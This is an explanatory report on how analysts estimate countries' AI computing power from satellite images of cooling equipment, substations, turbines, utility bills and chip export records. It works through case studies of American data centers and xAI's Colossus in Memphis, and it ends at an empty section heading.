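# Estimating other countries' AI computing power from satellite images, power records and trade data

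## What analysts are trying to measure, and the two ways of getting there

Companies train and run artificial intelligence models on specialised chips. The number of these chips that a country's companies can use limits how large a model they can train and how many people they can serve. Few owners publish that number, so outside analysts estimate it from what they can photograph or look up: data center buildings, power equipment, tenders, customs records, company accounts, court files and cloud contracts. Most of the work concerns China, because the US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips there in October 2022 and wants to know how well the restriction works.

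### Who wants the number and who estimates it

Washington's stated worry is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, argues in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that large amounts of computing power let a rival train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A government that rations chips to a rival also needs to know how many the rival gets anyway. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count every chip China can use, argues that without a credible figure all judgments about the controls rest on hunches. And if states ever sign agreements that limit AI, someone will have to check compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite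 images as one way to do this, since companies' own publications are not enough.

Few organisations publish estimates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates chip sales and smuggling. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented an open database of large AI data centers that draws on satellite images and permits. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, uses trade and corporate records. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tracks chip designs and factories. Reporters at Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times also publish facts that are not in public records, usually from unnamed sources.

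These groups use one another's estimates. ChinaTalk takes its counts of Nvidia and Huawei chips largely from Epoch and its figure for chips smuggled in 2024 from CNAS, so two published totals may agree partly because they share inputs.

Analysts who use open sources can publish their inputs so that others can redo the calculation. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages, recruit insiders and point their own satellites, but outsiders cannot check their estimates or even learn whether they exist. ChinaTalk, for example, can only hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate. Some of the government's advantage comes from reports that companies must file. Exporters who apply to sell certain chips to China must list the chips' remote users, and the November 2026 rule requires monthly reports for shipments to American-owned companies in five countries, according to Katten's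 *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether any of these filings will be made public.

### The units

AI compute is the combined processing capacity of chips specialised for AI, and Epoch AI uses "compute" in this sense throughout its data. It excludes any other computing at the same site. If a data center has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are built for AI, and 50,000 ordinary server processors, only the H100s count towards its AI compute.

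Analysts measure AI compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). They convert a chip by dividing its rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, is about 0.15 H100e by ChinaTalk's figures, so 10,000 H20s equal about 1,500 H100e.

IT power is the electrical power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment, the imagined site has 14 megawatts of IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power. A site that draws 17.5 megawatts to run 14 megawatts of computers has a PUE of 1.25.

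The H100e is a convenient unit, but it leaves out a good deal, most importantly memory. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model for users), even though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100e. A total in H100e is therefore a better measure of the capacity to train models than of the capacity to run them for users.

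H100e figures also ignore networking, so they can overstate or understate a system's useful computing power. Nvidia's H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, still counts as a full H100e, although the slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips must work on one model. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that directly connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and finds that their number more than makes up for the weakness of each. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, the system comes to about 295 H100e, the same as 384 of those chips spread across unconnected rooms. The figures also leave out the effect of software, because they are based on the manufacturer's rating for peak speed. ChinaTalk considers it an open question how much of that speed Huawei's chips and programs deliver in practice.

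American regulators no longer rely only on a count of operations. Their licensing rule for H200-class chips (Federal Register, 2026) sets separate limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Analysts still use the H100e mostly because rated operations are the only figure they can find for nearly every chip.

### Starting from the site, starting from the supply

One way to an estimate begins with a building. Epoch finds candidate sites through company announcements, news, databases, social media and imagery, studies satellite pictures together with whatever permits and disclosures exist, and then applies models that yield IT power and AI compute. In its simplest form the last part is a chain of divisions:

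AI compute (H100e) = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per chip × H100e per chip

For the imagined site, dividing 17.5 megawatts by 1.25 gives 14 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough to power 10,000 chips, or 10,000 H100e if they are H100s.

Every term in the calculation involves some guesswork, but some involve more than others. Analysts seldom know the facility power and often infer IT power directly from the cooling units on the roof, using a formula that they can test on American sites. The chips are harder to identify because satellite images don't show what is inside the racks. Only a few operators, including xAI, have disclosed the types and numbers of their chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of Epoch's data, relies mostly on estimates that assume a site holds the best-selling chips, with adjustments for the company (Google mostly uses its own). That assumption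 is reasonable in the United States, but the same building in China might hold Huawei chips, H20s or smuggled Nvidia chips. The difference between these chips is far larger than any error in the power estimate. If the imagined site ran on H20s, even twice as many of them would come to only 3,000 H100e. The method also works only for sites that analysts have found.

The other way starts with the chips. ChinaTalk's version adds up four quantities: chips Chinese companies bought legally from abroad, chips smuggled in, chips Chinese companies made, and chips abroad that Chinese customers can rent. Its ranges are wider where it relies more on guesswork. For legal purchases, the top of the range is only about 1.4 times the bottom, because the sellers are listed companies that report their sales. The ratio is about two for Chinese-made chips, three for rented chips, and seven for smuggled chips.

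Each of these quantities is hard to estimate for a different reason. Nvidia sold the A100, its main AI chip before the H100, all over the world, so the Chinese share of early sales is an estimate. Counting processors as they leave the factory can easily overstate domestic production, because a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China is short of. Epoch AI expects this shortage to hold Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's, measured as AI compute. Smugglers don't publish sales records. For rented chips, ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves companies based in China, and none would answer.

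A site estimate gives the chips' location but often can't identify their user, because a data hall in Malaysia full of chips for a Chinese customer looks like any other Malaysian hall. Supply counts identify the user, but most of the chips they cover have no known location. Anyone combining the two methods must avoid counting the Malaysian hall twice or leaving it out altogether. ChinaTalk also ran a check based on demand, adding up the computing work that Chinese models require.

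### The export controls that shape the evidence

What analysts can find in the records depends heavily on which chips were legal when.

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad rule on chip exports, which restricted chips by arithmetic speed and by the speed of their links. This ended open sales of the A100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast but had slower links. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, restricted these chips too, and Nvidia then produced the much slower H20. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 only for China, so analysts don't have to guess what share of them went there.

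The same 2023 rule made other quantities harder to count. Smuggling became more attractive because Chinese buyers could no longer get the best chips legally, and ChinaTalk says it reached important volumes in 2024. The rental of computing power also grew. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters but did not expressly mention computing delivered over a network, and that chips flowed to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered renting.

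In April 2025 the government also required a licence for the H20, and sales stopped. That summer it agreed to grant licences, though the Institute for Progress, a think tank, later described the approved quantities as limited. The Trump administration went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that it would approve sales of the H200, which has the H100's rated speed and better memory. The rule of 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped each product's shipments to China at half of its American sales.

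Beijing then held up the chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the number of licensed buyers was growing while deliveries remained negligible. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle (*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). In November Reuters reported, citing two people, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it no longer shipped licensed chips of this generation to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter, and gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

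Those last figures are hard to reconcile. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 a chip. Reuters put the price of an eight-chip H200 server on the Chinese market at more than $900,000 in October, three times the price a year before. Even the older price works out to about $37,000 a chip, so one quarter's sales would cover roughly a tenth of the stock. Perhaps Nvidia booked the rest in other quarters or under other headings, or perhaps the two sources had the number wrong. Until somebody explains the gap, the 600,000 figure is a lead to investigate and should not be included in a total.

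The latest rule change, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it provides a company headquartered in China with more computing than a set threshold, which The Vanguard USA equates with about 750 H100s. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless they are for American-owned firms, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with its own exceptions. Operators who already provide Chinese companies with computing above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. The rule may shrink the rental market, so counts of rented chips from before then may become outdated.

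### Planned, built, installed, in use

Announcements and news reports use "capacity" for at least four things, and a good many startling numbers come from mixing them up.

| Stage | Meaning | Where evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | What an owner has announced or an authority has approved | Tenders, permits, press statements |
| Built capacity | Finished halls with working power and cooling | Satellite images, substations, utility filings |
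| Installed chips | Chips in racks, connected and able to run | Company disclosures, contracts, occasionally court files |
| Chips in use | Installed chips that are doing work | Metered power, operators' own statements; rarely public |

Years can separate the first stage from the second. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites in Epoch's database take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Some plans never reach construction. Even a hall with power and cooling may be half empty, so an estimate based on its cooling units gives the number of chips it could hold.

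Supply counts record chips sold or shipped, some of which may be sitting in a warehouse, as the H200s in Hong Kong apparently are. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Chips also wear out, and ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract those that have failed. Both methods therefore tend to overstate how many of the chips they have found are in use, but they also miss some sites and shipments, which lowers their estimates.

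The number of chips a company is licensed to receive can be far higher than the number delivered. ByteDance's American licence is understood to allow up to 100,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), but about 10,000 had arrived by August. Neither figure is a count of chips in use.

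## Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment: tests on American data centers

Almost all the electricity a computer draws turns into heat, which a data center has to remove from the building. At most large AI sites the cooling equipment stands outdoors, so an analyst can count the units from above and estimate how much power the computers inside draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts do this. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis also has a model that uses satellite images, but keeps the model private and sells the results to companies.

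The coolers are outdoors because AI companies pack their chips tightly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) takes up about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners can't remove heat that fast, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the hall.

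From there the heat usually goes to a cooling tower or an air-cooled chiller. In a cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller works like a large refrigerator, blowing air over coils of refrigerant. Analysts have to tell these machines apart because a tower fan and a chiller fan indicate very different amounts of heat.

### Finding and recognising a site

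Epoch AI's analysts often start with a report that narrows the search to a county or a town. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio. When images aren't enough to locate a site, they use AI tools to search for documents, and a permit often gives the address.

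Data halls and warehouses both look like big pale rectangles from above, so the analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation together. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top. Backup generators are narrower boxes in a row beside the hall and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, have no fans. An American substation is usually an open grey lot full of metal frames and transformers, whereas in China the equipment is often under a roof and can be identified only by the cables coming out. If a large building has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse.

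These steps need images of different resolutions. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are enough to date when land was cleared and roofs appeared. To identify generators, substations and cooling equipment, the Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. Counting the small fans on a chiller requires about 30 centimetres or better. A recent image of that quality costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, so analysts can't order one of every site every week.

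### From fans to megawatts and chips

Once the analysts have counted the units, they apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity with a statistical model that it fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a unit's type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers to predict how much heat the unit can remove. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models.

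The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights, which the coolers must remove along with the heat from the IT equipment. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is more than 1 and less than the peak PUE. Peak PUE compares the site's facility and IT power capacities, while an ordinary published PUE compares the energy used over a period. The peak figure should be a little higher than the average one, since cooling systems use the most power on hot days. By default, the analysts assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

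The last step goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The first overhead covers the power drawn by processors, memory and network gear in the chip's server, and the second covers other computing equipment in the hall. Together they multiply a chip's rated power by about 1.74 in a Blackwell cabinet. A chip rated at 1.2 kilowatts needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, and 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 48,000 of them.

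Where the chip type is unknown, the analysts infer it from what the company was buying a quarter earlier. They assume two generations of Google's own chips for a Google hall that opened in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200 for a Microsoft hall that opened by mid-2025. This could be circular, because part of Epoch's data on who owns which chips comes from its study of data centers, but Epoch says it uses only the independent part here.

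### Omaha: checking the cooling model against a permit

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model uses these details to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document for the site lists its cooling capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The flow therefore equals 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The model's figure is less than 1% lower.

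This is a good result for estimating cooling capacity from fans, but it doesn't test the second step, estimating the computers' power from cooling capacity. Even for the first step, the permit figure is a nominal rating, because the conversion assumes that every tower cools its water by a standard 10 degrees Fahrenheit. At Omaha, cooling of 210.5 MW would serve 175 to 210 MW of IT power with an overhead between 1 and 1.2, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps Google installed spare towers or runs them well below their rating. If 79 MW is right, an analyst relying only on the towers would have estimated the building's IT power at more than twice its true value.

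### Abilene: six estimates and one choice

The analysts had much more evidence for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. High-resolution images show rows of boxes with 24 fans each, which they identified as air-cooled chillers. The developer, Crusoe, had published the power capacity and the number of chips. The analysts also had an air permit application with blueprints and a builder's account of the substations, and they could see gas turbines on the site.

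Epoch AI used such evidence to obtain six values for one building's total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. It chose 147 MW, the value it judged most trustworthy and consistent, rather than an average or the midpoint of the range, which is about 165 MW.

The arithmetic suggests that the chip count mattered most. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its data, shows 100,800 chips added for each of the last two pairs of buildings, or 50,400 per building. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip and with the factor of 1.74, each building needs about 105 MW of IT power. Multiplying by the default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 147 MW. Epoch considers chip-based estimates more reliable than cooling-based ones, so giving the chip count the most weight would make sense. If Epoch did so, Abilene mainly shows how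 well the method works when a company has disclosed its chips.

Later evidence supported the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Oracle executive told investors on 10 September 2026 that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been delivered to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, about 2% below the 105 MW that the database then implied. Crusoe had earlier reported the same IT power, and Epoch already had that figure, so Oracle's statement confirms Crusoe's number but doesn't independently test the estimate from the chillers.

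The images were less reliable for determining when buildings started operating. On 24 March 2026 Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but in late April Oracle said that only 200 MW was operating, which fits the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI now dates the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. The database lists the last two buildings as operating since 1 November because Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had seven months before it started. Oracle has given no date for them, so a quarter of the campus's listed 824 MW depends on this comparison.

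### How accurate the method is

Epoch AI reports that its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it found the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it compared the cooling model's estimates with a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and they were between 77% and 118% of that value. Its further analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

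The range of 77% to 118% likely overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch tuned the model using reference data from the same sites. Epoch says in a note that the largest error was higher before the tuning, which also drew on theoretical considerations. A fair test would apply the finished model to sites that played no part in the tuning. Errors there would probably be larger, but the published figures don't show by how much. Some of the reference values are also estimates themselves.

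The factor of 1.4 is the better guide for a new site. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure is between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five. Most estimates of AI compute come with 90% intervals instead of 80%. A 90% interval here would need a factor of about 1.5, assuming the errors are lognormally distributed.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that errors could be even larger, with a cooling unit's actual capacity ranging from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts can't tell how fast the fans they count are turning, which is one source of the uncertainty.

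When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it said it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That seems fair for a site like Abilene, where documents and images agree, but it is too generous for a site with images alone. Having only images is more common outside the United States, where permits are often harder to find. Cooling equipment may also look different in other countries.

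### Fairwater and the Amazon sites

The worst error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment, not miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the analysts mistook the large fans for those of cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which they considered unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, in which the fluid stays inside closed pipes and no water evaporates.

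Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, along the sides of the complex. They are slightly bigger than the cooling-tower fans in Omaha, but they only blow air over pipes, which removes much less heat than the Omaha fans do by helping water evaporate. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 MW of IT power for the first building. If all 172 fans serve that building, each cools about 2 MW of computers, compared with 15 MW of nominal cooling per fan in Omaha.

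The estimate stayed too high for some time. In *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025), Epoch AI projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, around a gigawatt each, and warned that these figures were more speculative than its others. The current figure for the first building corresponds to about 440 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, less than half the gigawatt projected. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, had concluded from photographs that Fairwater was a 450 MW project Microsoft was known to be building in Mount Pleasant. Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model as a basis for its Fairwater estimate. Its total for the finished campus is now 2,263 MW of IT power, but Microsoft has since redesigned the later phases, so the old and new totals describe different plans.

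An implausible result at least alerts analysts to a possible mistake. If the same mistake had made a 100 MW hall look like a 300 MW one, they might not have noticed it from the size of the building. In Wisconsin, they could check the estimate against Microsoft's own description of the cooling system, but operators elsewhere may not publish one.

The model can't be used at Amazon's standard data centers, because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* covers a campus in Indiana that Amazon cools directly with air. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the campus first in the world among the sites Epoch AI tracks, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. For New Carlisle, the analysts used regulatory filings, the efficiency of Amazon's chips and reports by others, along with images. Epoch AI expects such designs to become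 less practical as companies pack more power into each cabinet, but for now a building without visible coolers can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### The objection that images cannot show the chips

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power and its governance, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of AI computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, analysts can hardly determine the type of chip, number of chips or power consumption from an image.

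The Federation of American Scientists concedes that images can't show the chips, but says they still let outsiders independently verify construction and visible equipment and make broad estimates of capacity. It also suggests that pictures taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of cabinets the builders have planned. Epoch AI works around the lack of visible chips by estimating power from the coolers, then inferring the chips from power and purchasing records.

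These replies are stronger for power capacity than for actual consumption. On capacity, the objection is weaker than it was in 2024. Abilene and the error figures show that an analyst can usually get within a factor of 1.4 if the coolers are visible and correctly identified. For consumption, Epoch AI says that data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, but a photograph doesn't show where in that range a particular site falls. Thermal images might help. Epoch already uses some taken by drones to judge whether a site is running, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests trying a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres.

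Heim and Pilz are still right about chip type, because an analyst could measure a site's coolers perfectly and still misjudge its compute by assuming the wrong chips. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI revised its entry for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, in eastern China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimate of AI compute fell by almost half, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, because Epoch had changed its view of which chips were inside. It had assumed about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The new version has about 23,000 of them, together with other Huawei chips and about 84,000 of Nvidia's much slower H20s. The number of chips changed along with their type because it depends on how much power each one needs.

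### How much of the world's AI compute the database covers

Epoch AI's database started in November 2025 with 13 American data centers, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it had 86 sites, which held an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its estimate for 6 November 2026 is 45%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%.

Epoch AI calculates this percentage by comparing the AI compute at the sites it tracks with the total in its own database of chip sales. Both numbers are estimates, so the interval is wide. The known sites might hold less than a third of the world's AI compute or more than three quarters. Epoch AI leaves out some of the rest deliberately, since it mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest. Sites under about 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

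The 45% coverage figure is also a global average, and most of the sites are American. Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to correct the imbalance, but coverage of any one country could still be far above or below the average. Scaling up from the Chinese sites in the database as if they made up 45% of China's AI compute would therefore be unreliable.

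## Reading power supply: substations, turbines and utility filings at xAI's Colossus

A data center can't run more chips than it has power for, so analysts can use records of its power supply to estimate an upper limit on its AI compute. Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much they can learn from such records. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started it up in mid-2024 in a former Electrolux factory. The site is unusually well documented because a public utility supplies it with power and environmental groups have fought its gas turbines.

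### Three substations

The utility is Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which gets its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. In a public statement in May, MLGW (2025) said the site had a supply of 150 MW, with 8 MW from an existing substation next door and 142 MW from a new one that xAI had paid for. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and a further substation was under construction to deliver it, but TVA had not yet approved the request.

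In July 2024 MLGW published a satellite picture marking the first two substations, with 8 MW for the old one and 150 MW for the planned one. An image from October 2025 showed a third substation, southeast of the hall and about as large as the 150 MW one. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists inferred from its size that it could also supply about 150 MW, which matches xAI's second request.

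The match is less impressive than it looks. MLGW had announced the second request five months before the image, so the test was not blind. The two substations also serve the same customer on the same grid and were built around the same time, so they probably share a design. Comparing a substation in Memphis with one in another country would be much riskier.

The Federation of American Scientists calls the inference only marginally accurate because the comparison substation supplies 142 MW, not 150. But the 142 MW and the old substation's 8 MW add up to the 150 MW that TVA had approved, so the 142 MW probably reflects the contract and is weak evidence of the equipment's capacity. A substation's rating is the most its transformers can carry, and the customer may be entitled to less. The planned split between substations can also differ from the final one. In 2024 MLGW intended to raise the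 old substation to 50 MW and add 100 MW elsewhere. The total was right, but the old substation later supplied only 8 MW.

The two requests total 300 MW. That falls within the range of roughly 200 to 500 MW that Epoch AI's cooling model gives for the site, but the range is so wide that this is a weak check. The utility's figure is more informative than the model's.

In 2025, part of the 300 MW was still a forecast. MLGW expected to deliver the second half by December at the latest. TVA's board authorised up to 150 MW of additional firm power for xAI only in February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. If that was the same request, as seems likely, an analyst who counted the substation's 150 MW as soon as it became visible would have done so about four months before the board approved the power.

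### Gas turbines

An analyst using only grid records would have missed most of the site's early power. xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in July 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the chips would need 140 MW before cooling, but the old substation supplied 8 MW. Gas-fired generators on the site provided the rest.

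Early reports counted 14 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 35 MW. With the 8 MW from the grid, that would run at most about 31,000 H100s, even if cooling used no power. A letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, Pallone (2026), lists at least 16 turbines with 105 MW by June 2024, which raises the limit to about 81,000. Either xAI had more generators than these counts include, or many of the 100,000 chips weren't yet running at full power. Analysts can use power evidence this way to challenge a claim about how many chips are in use, but only after finding all the power sources.

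The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* reported that aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 MW. The law center, which represents opponents of the project, got the photographs from a chartered aeroplane. Satellite images could also have shown the turbines.

Accounts of the permits differ. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines. According to Pallone, xAI applied for 15 in January 2025 and the county health department issued the permit that July. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* adds that xAI described these 15 as permanent. The later dates are more credible because Pallone cites the permit itself. The county considered the temporary turbines exempt, while the law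 center called them illegal. Anyone sizing the site from the permit application would have counted 15 turbines when 35 were there.

Pallone's letter also misdates the increase to 35 turbines. It places the increase between June 2025 and March 2026, but earlier photographs already showed all 35. The correct dates are probably a year earlier. By October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists could see only 12 turbines.

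Even with a correct count of generators, an analyst can tell little about power without knowing the models. Thirty-five 2.5 MW generators would produce about 88 MW, while thirty-five of General Electric's TM2500, a 35 MW turbine on a trailer, would produce 1,225 MW. Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a data firm that tracks power projects, points out in *Bypassing the Grid* that air permits often list the models and their capacities. He checks permits against satellite images to see which equipment has arrived.

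Adding turbine and grid capacity together can also overstate how much power a site uses, because one may be replacing the other. At Colossus in spring 2025, the sum would have been 572 MW, with 422 MW from turbines and 150 MW from the grid. By then the site had 200,000 chips, which would need about 280 MW of IT power if all were H100s, or 340 to 390 MW with cooling and other overheads. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI planned to remove about half the turbines now that the new substation was working and keep the others for the second phase. The grid power was therefore about to replace some of the turbine capacity.

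Adding turbine capacity to grid capacity could also mislead at Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site. According to Pallone, the company said its temporary turbines there could generate at least 1,445 MW. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that when TVA connected the site, Musk said the grid would add almost a gigawatt. Together the two figures come to about 2.4 GW, around twice the 1.2 GW Skidmore gives for the data center. Skidmore also notes that the company, now part of SpaceX, had reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over the next year. TVA did not confirm Musk's figure or how much power was available immediately.

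### What heat reveals

Thermal images can show whether a turbine is running, which ordinary photographs can't. Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes how the law center sent up a photographer in an aeroplane with a handheld thermal camera. DeSmog reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. Floodlight's reporters later used a thermal drone to film Colossus 2's turbines, which are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

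The thermal images make it unlikely that xAI was keeping most of the 35 turbines as spares. They don't show how much electricity the turbines were producing, because a turbine at half load also has a hot exhaust. If the 33 hot turbines were of average size, they could have produced up to about 398 MW, but they may have produced far less. A flight also covers only a few minutes, and the turbines might have been off the next day.

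The Federation of American Scientists suggests trying a thermal satellite, which could make similar observations where nobody can fly a plane or drone. It might detect heat from the walls and roofs of data halls, from chillers and from substations, but the Federation has no results yet. A satellite might well distinguish a busy hall from an empty one. Converting the heat into megawatts would be harder, because a roof's temperature also depends on sun, wind and insulation, and a cooling tower releases much of its heat as water vapour.

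Night-light images, which economists use to estimate economic activity where statistics are poor, look even less promising. They record outdoor lighting, and the public data has pixels several hundred metres wide. A data hall has few windows, so a lit car park or a neighbouring factory could easily outshine it whether or not the chips are running.

### Connected capacity and energy drawn

MLGW's 150 MW is connected capacity, the most the site may draw from the grid at any moment. The energy it draws over a year depends on how much of that capacity it uses. At a constant 150 MW, it would draw 1,314 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

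Utility bills come closest to measuring the energy. xAI's bills for 2025 averaged $4.5 million a month for electricity, according to Hardiman, in *From partial records to massive bills*, a report in The Daily Memphian. They rose in April, when the site appears to have connected fully to the new substation. The public part of the story gives no kilowatt-hours, but a rough conversion is possible:

average power = annual bill ÷ price per kilowatt-hour ÷ 8,760 hours

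At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, $54 million buys 1,080 GWh, an average of 123 MW over the year. At 7 cents, it buys about 771 GWh, or 88 MW. These prices are guesses, and part of the bill may not be for energy, because large customers usually also pay for their peak demand. The 150 MW connection sets a lower limit on the average price. If xAI had drawn its full capacity all year, it would have paid 4.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. It drew less before April, so it must have paid more than that on average.

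These bills cover only electricity from the grid, not what the turbines generated, so even accurate bills could understate the site's consumption. To estimate the rest, an analyst would need to know how much gas the turbines burned.

The grid power also came with conditions. TVA's chief executive told Louisville Public Media (2024) that xAI had committed to install batteries and to be able to cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request. MLGW later confirmed that there was a signed agreement on these terms. So on the hottest afternoons, the site may draw much less than 150 MW from the grid while its chips keep running on batteries or turbines.

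Water bills show a similar gap between plans and use. Early projections put Colossus's water use at more than a million gallons a day, but the highest figure in the 2025 bills that The Daily Memphian (2025) reviewed was about 381,000. An analyst who estimated cooling from the projection would have got a figure that was far too high.

### Permits and grid requests

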